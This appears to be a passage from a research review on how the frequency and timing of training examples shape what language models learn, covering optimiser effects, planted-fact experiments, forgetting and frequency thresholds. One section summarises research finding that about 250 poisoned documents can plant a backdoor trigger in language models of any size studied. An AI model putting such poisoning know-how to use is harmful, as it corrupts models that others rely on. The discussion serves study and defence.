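Under gradient descent, the loss on a class depends only on πt, which is proportional to the exposure count, so every class reaches a given loss after the same number of exposures. This is the fixed threshold that the simple frequency rule assumes. Under sign descent, every class reaches a given loss at the same time, regardless of its frequency. A class that is 1,000 times as common has had 1,000 times as many exposures by then, so the threshold is proportional to frequency.

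The experiments agree with the first result and partly with the second. Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, and grouped the tokens by frequency, with each group covering about 10% of the text. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them.

To check that frequency was the cause, they altered MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, made by copying digits and putting a barcode in the corner. Half of the data then belonged to common classes and half to classes that were 1,000 times rarer. Gradient descent easily learned the original dataset, but it made almost no progress on the rare half of the new one. Adam learned from both halves. The same gap appeared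 when every step used the whole dataset, so it can't be due to random batches that contain no rare examples.

But frequency alone does not produce the gap. If the examples are so different that the network can fit each one separately, gradient descent learns rare classes as quickly as common ones. The results are mostly about how well the networks fit their training data, although Kunstner and colleagues saw similar patterns for GPT-2 on text it had not been trained on.

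### Skills that fall like dominoes

Networks trained with Adam don't learn everything at once, as they would if Adam behaved like sign descent and sign descent removed the effect of frequency completely. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer a reason in *Physics of Skill Learning*. They used Adam to train a network on two sparse parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, whereas the 1/p rule predicts ten times as long. Progress on the rare task sped up only when the network had finished learning the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect.

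When skills share parameters, the gradient for each parameter is a sum of contributions from several skills. While the network is still far from learning the common skill, that skill's contribution is usually much larger and determines the sign of the sum, so sign descent moves nearly every parameter in the direction that improves it. Once the network has learned the common skill, its contribution shrinks to almost nothing, and the rare skill's contribution determines the sign.

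In a small example, sharing parameters determined whether the parts of a loss fell together or one after another. Liu and colleagues used sign descent to minimise a loss with four parts, weighted 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. When each part depended on its own parameter, all four fell together, as in the analysis by Kunstner and colleagues. When they mixed the parameters so that every part depended on all of them, the parts fell in order from the largest weight to the smallest.

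They describe the competition between skills with a simple equation:

speed of learning skill i ∝ pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀)

Here uᵢ is the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, and N₀ is movement wasted on noise. How fast the network learns a skill depends on that skill's frequency relative to all the other unfinished skills. More common skills are always ahead in this model, so frequency still determines the order, but predicting when a skill will be learned also requires knowing what else is in the data.

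The Domino model is the extreme case. There is no waste, and each skill is far more common than the next. The network learns one skill at a time, and each takes the same time t₀, so

time to learn n skills = n · t₀

The number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the quantization model it grows more slowly, as the number of steps to the power 1/(α + 1). For the frequencies in the 2023 experiment, the learning times relative to the most common subtask would be:

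| Place in the ranking | Proportional to 1/p | Measured trend, p^(−0.81) | Domino model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 25 | 14 | 10 |
| 100 | 630 | 190 | 100 |
| 500 | 6,000 | 1,100 | 500 |

The measured trend lies between the two models, though its last entry is extrapolated well beyond the 200,000 training steps. This is reasonable, since Adam behaves like something between gradient descent and sign descent. In simulations with two skills, Liu and colleagues found that the delay for the rarer one grew roughly as 1/p with gradient descent, levelled off at a factor of two with sign descent, and grew slowly with Adam.

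Liu and colleagues also repeated the 500-subtask experiment with four combinations of the Adam settings that control how long past gradients affect updates. The exponents for both training steps and network size varied with the settings. No combination matched the Domino model exactly. With the best-performing settings, the exponents mostly fell between the predictions of the Domino model and those of the quantization model. The frequencies were the same in every run, so the learning schedule depends on the optimiser as well as the data.

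The Domino model also predicts that the loss falls with the same exponent for training steps as for model size. Liu and colleagues point out that this fits the corrected Chinchilla exponents better than the quantization model does. The prediction also fits the newer training runs described earlier fairly well. The two exponents are within 0.03 of each other in five of the six fits, while the quantization model's prediction is that close in three. But the Domino model can't be literally true of language. In a Zipfian distribution, the 100th item is only about 1% more common than the 101st, and Liu and colleagues found that skills with such similar frequencies improve at overlapping times instead of one by one.

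### When prerequisites decide

The skills in most of these experiments were independent. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) changed multitask sparse parity so that one subtask could build on others. More than one control bit could be on, and the answer was the parity of all the task bits belonging to the chosen subtasks. They used four simple subtasks, each depending on four of 64 task bits, and a composite subtask that combined all four and so depended on 16 bits. Each of the five made up a fifth of the data.

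The networks learned the simple subtasks before the composite one, although all five were equally common. Of the 40 networks with two hidden layers, 27 learned the composite subtask within 2 billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million.

Michaud and colleagues then removed the simple subtasks and trained on the composite one alone. This raised its frequency from 20% to 100%, but none of the 40 networks learned it, even after 2 billion examples. The successful networks in the first experiment had typically needed no more than about 40 million examples of the composite subtask. A forecast based on the composite subtask's frequency would have predicted that networks would learn it sooner in the second experiment.

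This is likely because parity becomes much harder as the number of bits increases. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that can already compute the four simple parities only has to combine their results. In line with this, networks with one hidden layer, which have less room for intermediate steps, did worse. Of the 40 networks, 19 learned the composite subtask, and they took much longer.

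Thirteen of the 40 deeper networks never learned the composite subtask, even though the simple subtasks appeared in their training data at the same frequencies as for the other 27. Whether a network learns a skill this hard at all can depend on its random starting point.

Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and don't know how common such strong effects are in real data. The dependence is also less absolute than this experiment suggests. Minniti and colleagues propose that

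learning time ∝ κ / p

where κ is the skill's conditional complexity, meaning how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. A prerequisite lowers κ for the skills that build on it, but a high enough frequency can make up for its absence.

One experiment used pairs of parity tasks in which the "child" task combines the answer to the "parent" task with a further parity. When the child tasks were 1.1 times as common as their parents, the network learned the parents first. When the child tasks were five times as common, it learned most of them before their parents, apparently as separate tasks. So in this setting, a child task had to be somewhere between 1.1 and five times as common as its parent to offset the parent's simplicity.

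This formula is more realistic than τ/f but harder to use for forecasting, because it requires knowing κ for every skill in advance, and κ changes as the network learns.

### Equal frequencies, unequal difficulty

Parity tasks are unusual in giving no credit for partial progress, but Wang and colleagues found a similar effect of difficulty in arithmetic. They trained a small transformer on expressions made of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23). The 51.2 million training examples were split equally among ten expression lengths, with longer expressions requiring more operations. Only the final answer counted towards the loss.

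The transformer learned the lengths in order, from shortest to longest. It learned expressions of length one to three early, while the longest ones remained much harder until the end. At every point in training it had seen about the same number of examples of each length, so differences in exposure can't explain the order. The thresholds must therefore have differed widely, as the theory of learning artificial grammars would suggest. Long expressions involve more steps, but short ones may also teach the network operations that it reuses in longer ones, and this experiment does not separate these two explanations for the difference.

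Wang and colleagues also trained the model on a mixture in which the frequency of each length was inversely proportional to its square. About 65% of these examples had length one and only 0.6% had length ten. Wang and colleagues took the 5,955 test problems that the model learned within the recorded part of both runs and ranked them by when the model learned them in each run. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.87, so a large change in the frequencies had only a modest effect on the order.

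This result is only limited evidence that difficulty matters more than frequency, because the new mixture favoured the short expressions, which the model already learned first. Frequency and difficulty therefore predicted the same order. A better test would make the long expressions more common than the short ones and see whether the order reverses.

### When the common cases are the hard ones

Board games come closer to such a test. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself. They found that the frequencies of positions follow Zipf's law. They attribute this to the way games branch from the same starting position, which makes early positions common and most later ones rare.

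AlphaZero networks reduced their loss on positions in descending order of frequency, as the quantization model predicts, even though the more common positions are harder to model. This is some of the better evidence that frequency can outweigh difficulty. It is not a controlled experiment, because AlphaZero generates its own training data, and the positions in that data depend on what the network has already learned.

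Neumann and Gros also link frequency to cases where larger networks play no better than smaller ones. This tends to happen in games with an unusual frequency curve, where late-game positions are among the most common. Evidence suggests that larger networks get better at these late positions and worse at the early ones, which matter more for winning.

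## Planted facts: how many exposures a language model needs

Parity tasks and board games are very different from ordinary text. To control frequency in language, researchers invent people, write short biographies of them, and add each biography to the training data a chosen number of times. These people appear nowhere else in the data, so the researchers know exactly how often a model has been trained on each fact.

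Later experiments adapted the planted-fact setup that Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used in *Physics of Language Models*. Each person has a random name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. For every biography, a program picks one of 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffles the sentences. Each biography counts as one exposure to all of that person's facts. As a made-up example, the data may contain "Ada Quill Moreno was born in Lisbon", and the test is whether the model continues "Ada Quill Moreno's birthplace is" with "Lisbon".

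The varied wording matters because a model trained on a biography in only one wording can repeat it but can answer almost no questions about it, as Allen-Zhu and Li found in earlier work. A thousand copies of one sentence therefore teach a model less than a thousand rewordings of it.

### The plateau before the first fact

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked small transformers with about 44 million parameters throughout training. For each person, they used 20 sentence templates per attribute for training and kept five for testing, so a model could not pass the test by memorizing sentences. They compared the model's loss with the loss of an ideal model whose predictions use how common each city or employer is, but no information about any individual.

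Learning went through three phases. The model first learned the overall distribution of the attributes, which very quickly brought its loss down to that of the ideal model. The loss then stayed at that level, sometimes for a large part of training. The model started to link individuals to their attributes only after this plateau. The learning curves of single words have a similar plateau.

The length of the plateau grew almost linearly with the number of people. With twice as many people, each one appears half as often but the plateau lasts about twice as long, so the model leaves it after roughly the same number of exposures per person, as a fixed exposure threshold predicts. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the reason is statistical, because a model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the attributes belong to that person.

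During the plateau, however, the network mostly builds a mechanism for recalling facts that it uses for every person. Earlier research had found that transformers recall a fact in stages. An early layer combines the tokens of a name, the middle layers work like a lookup table that turns the name into stored information, and a late attention layer carries the relevant attribute to the position where the model predicts it. (Attention determines which earlier tokens influence a prediction.) Until the attention layer can do this, the error from a wrong birthplace spreads over irrelevant tokens instead of reaching the name, so the model learns little from it.

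Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a reference model and saving it at various points. They trained new models from scratch, but replaced their attention patterns with those of a saved reference model. The new models learned faster when the saved model was further through the plateau, and those given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Patterns from the first 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained network, probably because the model then attends to the type of attribute and little to the name.

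Since facts about different people depend on the same circuit, reading about one person can reduce the number of exposures needed for another. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making some people appear more often than others, according to a power law. The plateau was shortest with an exponent between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. Steeper distributions lengthened it again, likely because the model overfitted to a few very common people. After the plateau, unequal frequencies were a disadvantage because the model learned slowly about the rarest people. Training first on a small group and later on everyone worked better than any fixed distribution they tried.

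So the number of exposures a model needs to learn about an obscure person depends partly on how often famous people appear in its training data. It also depends on when the exposures occur, since a model retains little from biographies it is trained on during the plateau.

### Exposures and storage capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much knowledge a model can store in total, in bits. An attribute with 200 equally likely values contains about 7.6 bits, and all the facts about one person come to about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. A model's capacity ratio is the number of bits it has learned divided by its number of parameters.

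The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters and were trained on biographies of up to 20 million people. After 1,000 exposures to each person's biography, they stored at most about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the biographies of about 3.8 million people after 1,000 exposures each, or about 1.9 million people after 100 exposures each.

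Models with spare capacity learned nearly all the facts in both cases, so whether 100 exposures are enough for a given fact depends on how many other facts the model has to store. Different network designs stored about the same amount at 1,000 exposures, but at 100, models built like GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as models built like Llama or Mistral, two widely used families. Allen-Zhu and Li traced most of this difference to one type of layer that takes longer to train.

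The training data in these experiments contained only useful biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven eighths of the data "junk" biographies of 100 million other people. Hardly any of these people appeared more than once, so the model could learn almost nothing about them. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the model for eight times as long to keep the number of exposures to each useful biography the same.

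| Exposures per useful biography | Rest of the data | Approximate capacity for useful facts (bits per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 2 |
| 100 | None | 1 |
| 100 | 100 million other people | 0.05 |
| 300 | 100 million other people | 0.33 |
| 600 | 100 million other people | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 100 million other people | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1,000 other people | 1 |
| 100 | 100 million other people, with a marker on useful text | 0.5 |

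With the same 100 exposures, junk data cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Even 1,000 exposures did not quite restore it.

The second-to-last row helps to explain why. There, the rest of the data repeatedly described only 1,000 people. The useful biographies were just as far apart as in the rows above, but the model stored as much as it did without any other data. The damage therefore came from filling the gap between exposures with an endless supply of new facts, rather than from the longer gap alone.

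In the last row, every useful biography started with a special token, much as an encyclopedia page might start with the name of its website. This undid most of the damage, so the number of exposures a fact needs also depends on whether a model can recognise the kind of text that contains it.

### Forgetting between exposures

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, observed the effect of single exposures on much larger models. They continued training checkpoints of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and inserted 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the usual training data. Forty passages appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in the same words, and 40 appeared ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between exposures.

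After every training step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of each test sentence. Some sentences were copied from a passage, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several facts. The probability jumped after each exposure and then fell again. The jumps were largest for copied sentences and smallest for those that combined facts. A fact became more likely over time only because each jump started from a slightly higher level than the one before.

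The gain per exposure was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but it was about the same after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of earlier training. This differs from the plateau that Zucchet and colleagues found, where early exposures had little effect. The likely reason is that the 7-billion-parameter model had built its recall circuits long before it reached 170 billion tokens. The smaller model's earliest checkpoint behaved erratically, which suggests that smaller models take longer to start learning facts reliably.

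The models forgot quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The share of the gain that remained fell by a constant amount each time the elapsed time grew tenfold:

share left at t₂ ≈ share left at t₁ − a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

For the 7-billion-parameter model, a was between 0.14 and 0.26, most often around 0.2. It was usually lower when the passages were paraphrases. Identical copies gave larger gains, but those gains faded faster, and by the end the two methods had raised the probabilities by similar amounts.

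If this curve continues, it eventually reaches zero, and the model has lost everything it gained. Chang, Park and colleagues conclude that if the gap between exposures to a fact exceeds a certain limit, a model can never learn the fact, however long training lasts. Their estimates of this limit for the 7-billion-parameter model range from about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, with a median of about 230 billion. In a corpus of 3.90 trillion tokens, like that of OLMo 2, the median corresponds to 17 appearances. This figure is very uncertain, because they followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure and extrapolated the rest.

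The gap also depends on batch size. When Chang, Park and colleagues used batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, each exposure had a larger effect, but they estimated that the model would completely forget a fact sooner, after 2 to 9 billion tokens. With the smaller batches, a fact would have to appear dozens of times as often for the model to retain anything.

Because of forgetting, the total number of exposures to a fact may not predict whether a model learns it. Suppose that the gains from separate exposures add up and that each gain fades along the curve above, losing a quarter of its original size with every tenfold increase in time and vanishing after 100 billion tokens. For a fact that appears every billion tokens, the total gain levels off at about 11.5 times the gain from one fresh exposure. For a fact that appears every 10 billion tokens, it levels off at about 1.9 times. If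 a model needs five times the gain from one fresh exposure to produce the right answer, it will learn the first fact but never the second, even after thousands of exposures. Real gains may not simply add up, but the total levels off under any account of forgetting in which old exposures expire.

How much a model forgets depends on what it is trained on in the meantime. Zucchet and colleagues took models that had learned facts about one group of people and trained them on a new group. Within a few hundred steps, the models lost much of what they had learned about the first group, before they had learned much about the second. Their attention patterns barely changed, so the recall circuits seem to have stayed intact while new facts overwrote the old ones. Adding some of the old biographies to the new data reduced the loss but did not prevent the initial drop. Training on a subset of the old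 people did not cause this kind of loss. This agrees with the junk experiment, in which text between exposures did harm when it contained new facts but not when it was familiar.

### A threshold in frequency

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies with ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share of the training data. Their models used Pythia's architecture and ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

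In one series of experiments, Gu and colleagues trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people. When biographies made up between 10 and 25% of the data, the models recalled almost none of the facts. Above 30%, recall started to climb. For a model with 410 million parameters and biographies of 1.28 million people, accuracy rose from almost zero when biographies made up 30% of the data to 80% when they made up 40%. The same kind of jump occurred when the researchers kept the share of biographies constant and increased the size of the model, and when they replaced the biographies with exercises on calculating the slope of a line.

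Gu and colleagues found that longer training did not make up for a low share of biographies in the data, though it should have if a fixed number of exposures were enough. They kept the share at 20% and trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, 16 times as many as before. Each person appeared about 3,000 times, yet the model still recalled almost nothing. At two bits per parameter, it had room for all 320,000 biographies several times over.

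They also measured how long the small model took to reach a given accuracy as the share of biographies in the training data varied. When the share was above 40%, training time was proportional to one over the share, which fits the formula τ/f with a roughly constant τ. Below 40%, training time rose much faster, which means τ grew rapidly as the facts became rarer. At a 25% share, reaching 40% accuracy took more than 2.9 times as long as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares.

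Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of limited space, like packing a knapsack with the most valuable items. A model has a capacity of M bits and can use each bit either for biographies or for the countless patterns in web text. Suppose that the loss on web text follows a power law in capacity:

L(M) = C + A · M^(−α)

One more bit spent on web text then lowers this loss by about αA · M^(−α−1). One more bit spent on a biography lowers the total loss in proportion to f, the frequency of the fact. When biographies are a small part of the data, storing a fact is worthwhile only if

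f > αA · M^(−α−1)

A larger model has already learned the more useful patterns in web text, so using another bit of capacity on that text helps less, and rarer facts become worth storing. The frequency at which a fact must appear to be learned falls with model size M as 1/M^(α+1). The quantization model leads to the same exponent.

To check the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 people into 100 groups with different frequencies and looked for the rarest group that models of each size could recall with 80% accuracy. This threshold frequency fell with model size M as M^(−1.15), compared with a prediction of M^(−1.28) based on the loss on web text. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are 14 times rarer. The thresholds for models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters would differ by about a factor of two. Only the larger model would learn a skill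 whose frequency was between those thresholds, which may have been the case for comparing the areas of countries in OLMo 2.

One of their experiments is hard to explain without such a threshold. They started from a mixture in which a 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about 1.28 million people, then removed some of the people while keeping biographies' total share of the mixture the same. With 56.25% of the people left, the model recalled about 40% of the original facts, a total that includes the facts about the people removed. With 62.5% left, recall was close to zero again. Each remaining person appeared only 11% more often in the first of these runs than in the second.

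The theory describes a model that has trained long enough to make the best possible use of its capacity. The 70-million-parameter model, with more than 7,000 tokens per parameter, may have come close to that. Most models train on far fewer tokens per parameter, so a fact may appear too few times for them to learn it even when they have capacity left. Gu and colleagues also expect the jump to be less visible with a real source such as an encyclopedia, because its facts differ in frequency and difficulty and so cross the threshold at different points.

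### Facts seen between 1 and 256 times

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) studied rarer facts. They divided invented people evenly into nine groups, with each person appearing 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times during training, depending on the group. They trained some models only on biographies and others on a billion tokens of web text that included biographies of 20,000 people, which made up 7.2% of the data. The main model had about 29 million parameters in the first case and 43 million in the second.

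The models rarely learned facts that they had seen eight times or fewer in web text. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. Some facts needed more exposures than others, even though they all had the same form and were about equally hard. A forecast of how many exposures one such fact needs could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

When the training data was biographies alone, a few exposures were often enough by the end of training. Lu and Zhang found that the models they compared differed most on the facts being learned at the time, so the exposure count at which they differed most shows roughly how many exposures a fact needed at that stage. A fifth of the way through training, the difference was largest for people who had appeared about 50 times so far, out of an eventual 256. By the middle, it was largest for people with 8 to 16 exposures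 so far, and by the end for those with two to four. The threshold therefore fell more than tenfold within one run. Shared recall circuits would explain most of this, although the learning rate also fell to zero over the last fifth of training, which usually helps models to settle. In web text, the threshold was much higher and changed less.

Lu and Zhang mainly wanted to find out whether less precise arithmetic affects how language models learn rare facts. Developers usually train these models with 16-bit numbers. Newer chips can also work with 4-bit numbers, which saves computation but rounds every value heavily. Lu and Zhang simulated NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia, and trained pairs of models that differed only in the number format.

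They plotted recall against the number of exposures for both models and measured how far the 4-bit curve had shifted to the right. Averaged over recall levels from 20 to 80%, this shift gives the factor by which the 4-bit model needs more exposures:

| | Biographies only | Biographies in web text |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in loss on unseen text | 0.5% | 2% |
| Exposures needed compared with 16-bit training | 1.32 times | 1.52 times |
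| The same, with both models tested in 16-bit arithmetic | 1.26 times | 1.30 times |
| The same, compared at equal loss | 1.25 times | 1.22 times |

A developer who looked only at the loss would conclude that the two models were almost equally good, because frequent facts dominate the average. In the data with biographies only, half of the tokens that state a fact belong to people who appear 256 times, and both models have learned those facts. The 4-bit model's loss on facts is 0.46 bits higher when every fact counts equally, but only 0.06 bits higher when each fact is weighted by its frequency. For the web text, Lu and Zhang measured the loss on pages without any of the biographies, so that loss could not reflect the missing facts.

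Lu and Zhang traced part of the increase in exposures to noise in the gradients. Rounding only the calculations that produce the gradients barely changed the loss, but the model then needed 1.13 times as many exposures. Adding random noise of a similar size and pattern to 16-bit gradients had about the same effect. With the Adam optimizer, such noise makes every step smaller and also replaces part of each step that would otherwise carry information about the fact. To separate these effects, they doubled the noise and fed it to only one part of Adam at a time. The effect of smaller steps faded during training, but the noisier steps continued to slow learning and accounted for about two thirds of the total increase. Raising the learning rate did not help.

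Common remedies for 4-bit training repaired the loss more than they repaired recall. With biographies alone, an adaptation of Nvidia's published method closed 60% of the gap in loss but only 42% of the gap in exposures (on a logarithmic scale). Switching to 16-bit arithmetic for the last fifth of training did not help with rare facts that had appeared before the switch. Even for facts that first appeared afterward, about half of the deficit remained, so the model's earlier training still affected how efficiently it learned.

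The 4-bit format multiplied the threshold by roughly the same factor for rarer and more common facts. In web text, the factor was 1.44 at 30% recall and 1.48 at 70%. Ranking facts by frequency would therefore predict the order of learning about equally well for both formats, but learning times forecast from the 16-bit model would be off by about 50% for the 4-bit model. Whether this holds for large models is uncertain. The largest model in the study had 97 million parameters, none was trained on more than about a billion tokens, and the test questions used a sentence template from the training data.

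### Count or share

The experiments with biographies suggest that a fact's share of the data matters as well as its exposure count. Research on data poisoning seems to suggest otherwise. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave abnormally. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data.

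In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens, with more data for larger models. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant. According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, 250 were enough at every model size. Davies and Gal (2025), in a summary with the same title, point out that the largest model read over 20 times as much data as the smallest. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* puts the poisoned share at 0.00016% of the dataset, presumably the largest one. In the smallest model's dataset, the share would have been over 20 times as high.

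This is weaker evidence for a fixed exposure count than it first appears, because the models grew along with the datasets, and larger models can learn rarer things. In the theory of Gu and colleagues, the required frequency falls with model size as M^(−1.15), while the amount of data in this experiment rises roughly in proportion to M. The required number of exposures is the product of the two, so it should fall as M^(−0.15). Between the smallest and largest models, that is a drop of less than 40%, which could easily be mistaken for no change. A frequency threshold that depends on model size therefore predicts nearly the same result as a fixed exposure threshold.

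Telling them apart requires adding data without enlarging the model. Gu and colleagues came close to this when they trained a small model for longer on data with a low share of biographies, and thousands of exposures had no effect. Allen-Zhu and Li added junk data while keeping the model and the number of exposures the same, and the model stored far fewer useful facts. In both cases, a fixed number of exposures did not predict learning.

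A backdoor also takes up very little capacity compared with a collection of biographies, because all 250 documents teach the same simple behaviour, whereas 320,000 biographies contain millions of bits. Anthropic notes that the study covered only simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. The number of exposures may well be a good predictor of learning for a single association that has little competition and recurs before the model forgets it. In the largest dataset, the poisoned documents were on average about a billion tokens apart, much closer together than the longest useful gap that Chang, Park and colleagues estimated for a 7-billion-parameter model.

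For biographies in web text, the results of two studies agree better when exposures are measured by frequency than by count. Lu and Zhang's small models learned many facts from 32 exposures, while the somewhat larger model of Gu and colleagues failed to learn from 3,000, almost 100 times as many, though a larger model would be expected to need fewer. In terms of frequency, 32 exposures in a billion tokens is one every 31 million tokens, whereas 3,000 in 512 billion is one every 170 million. Lu and Zhang's models rarely learned facts with eight exposures or fewer, which is at most one every 125 million tokens. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, recall began to rise at about one exposure every 110 million. The close match is probably partly luck, since eight exposures may be too few at any frequency, and the two studies also differed in the number of people to be learned.

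## Altered text: changing how often an entity or a rule appears

Researchers can control frequency exactly with invented biographies, but only for made-up people in sentences built from templates. To study real countries, verbs and grammatical rules, they change how often these appear in ordinary text and train a new model on the result.

Changing how often an entity or a rule appears in the training text gives stronger evidence than counting mentions in unaltered text. Chan and colleagues found that larger countries tend to be mentioned more often in the OLMo 2 corpus, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. If a model knew more about large countries, we could not tell from the counts alone whether size or frequency was the cause.

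Changing only the frequency of an entity or rule is difficult. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) note in *Rewriting History* that small edits may have no measurable effect, while removing many documents also changes the mix of topics and the frequencies of other words. Several studies therefore include a control, such as a model trained on the same corpus with an equal amount of randomly chosen text removed.

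### Choosing the more familiar country

Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters to compare countries by area. Training made two passes over about a billion tokens, mostly from the OLMo 2 corpus. Models this small don't learn the task from natural text, so the researchers added sentences such as "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is Brazil" and varied how much of the data these sentences made up.

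A model could answer such a question in several ways. If it picks the more common name, it answers France, which appears 211.5 million times in the full corpus, compared with 67.3 million for Brazil. It also answers France if it always picks the name it reads first. It answers Brazil only if it compares the areas.

To find out which strategy a model was using, Chan and colleagues fitted a formula to its answers at each checkpoint:

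P(model picks country 1) = σ(a · log(n₁/n₂) + b · log(v₁/v₂) + c)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of mentions so far, v₁ and v₂ are the true areas, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The researchers tested every pair in both orders, so the constant c measures any preference for the first or second name. They then identified the dominant strategy by leaving out one term at a time and seeing which omission worsened the predictions most.

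| Share of comparison sentences | First strategy | Next strategy | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | More common name | Position, until the end | Never |
| 0.01% | More common name | Position, until the end | Never |
| 0.1% | More common name | Position, for a while | From about 2,500 steps |
| 1% | More common name | None | Within 1,000 steps |

The preference for common names was almost identical in all four cases, peaking at step 200 and fading by step 1,000, so it came from the natural text, not from the comparison sentences.

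Chan and colleagues conclude that a model learns the task only above a critical density of examples. A fixed threshold in the total number of examples seen would explain the result equally well. Each step processed about 262,000 tokens, so at a share of 0.1% the model had seen roughly 660,000 tokens of comparison sentences when it began to answer correctly. At 0.01%, it saw only about 200,000 in the whole run. It may have needed more training, and only a longer run at 0.01% could show whether it did.

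In most runs, the researchers tested the models on the same countries and pairs that appeared in the comparison sentences, so the models could have memorised the answers. To check, they trained one model on a 1% mixture and withheld a random 20% of the pairs. Late in training, the true areas influenced its answers about as much on the withheld pairs as on the others, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. It may still have worked out a ranking without knowing any areas, since each country appeared in around 170 other pairs. The check also doesn't cover the 0.1% mixture, the only one in which all three strategies appeared.

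### Zipfian against uniform text

To test whether unequal frequencies cause the early preference for common names, Chan and colleagues selected passages of natural text in which all countries appeared about equally often. In the original mixture, the most common country was mentioned about 6,800 times as often as the least common. Balancing the natural text reduced this ratio to 65, and balancing the comparison sentences as well reduced it to 11.

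The preference for common names was much weaker when the natural text was flattened, and it nearly disappeared when both parts were flattened. The models began to use the true areas earliest and relied on them most when both parts were flattened, and relied on them least when both were Zipfian. Comparisons of national income showed the same pattern. A likely reason is that a model can compare two countries only if it knows something about both, and most pairs include at least one country that is rare in Zipfian text.

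Both this result and the plateau experiments of Zucchet and colleagues suggest that natural text is too unequal for fast learning. Moderately unequal frequencies helped in those experiments, but a ratio of 6,800 across some 215 countries would correspond to an exponent of about 1.6, at least twice the values that worked best there.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, selecting passages to change how often each country appears also changes what the text is about. Chan and colleagues point out that a flat mixture has fewer passages about American politics and more about topics such as fruit in Madagascar, which may account for some of the faster learning. Second, when they repeated the experiment with people's birth years, flattening the comparison sentences weakened the early preference. They suggest that the natural text mattered less here because it mentions people much less often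 than countries.

The preference for common names never disappeared completely. Even late in training on Zipfian text, the models were more accurate when the right answer was the more common country.

### The same shortcut in larger models

Chan and colleagues found the same order of strategies in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, whose training data had no added comparison sentences. The 32-billion-parameter model started to compare areas correctly after about 400 billion tokens, well before the 13-billion-parameter model, while the two smaller models never did.

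They also tested the largest model on 18 tasks about countries, US states, universities, films and people. At its first public checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of its answers on 15 tasks, including eight of the nine where the correct answer is the smaller or earlier item. The more common name is usually wrong on those nine, so the model's answers reflected frequency rather than partial knowledge of the facts. Later strategies mostly appeared in the same order as in the small models, though the model skipped some.

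Nobody altered the data of these larger models, so the causal evidence comes only from the small ones. Still, the agreement between small and large models is an encouraging sign that small training runs could predict large ones.

The shortcut can also make a skill seem learned when it isn't. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 68% accuracy on country areas after 17 billion tokens, dropped to 53% by 21 billion, and never got back to 68%. If mentions and areas both followed bell curves on logarithmic scales, always choosing the more common country would be right about 71% of the time, so the early score probably came mostly from this shortcut. With a pass mark of 65%, the model would have counted as having learned the task at its first checkpoint.

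### Adding and removing real facts

Nadkarni and colleagues changed when particular facts appeared in the training data of OLMo 2 models. Starting from early checkpoints of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, they altered the documents for the next 500 or 150 steps and reran those steps. They tested facts, such as the capital of a country, that the original model had first answered correctly at the end of those steps.

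Replacing every document that contained both names in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", lowered the models' accuracy on those facts. Moving such documents earlier, from the next stretch of training, led the models to answer more of the facts early. This is direct evidence from real text that the timing of exposure affects when models learn a fact, at least over a short period.

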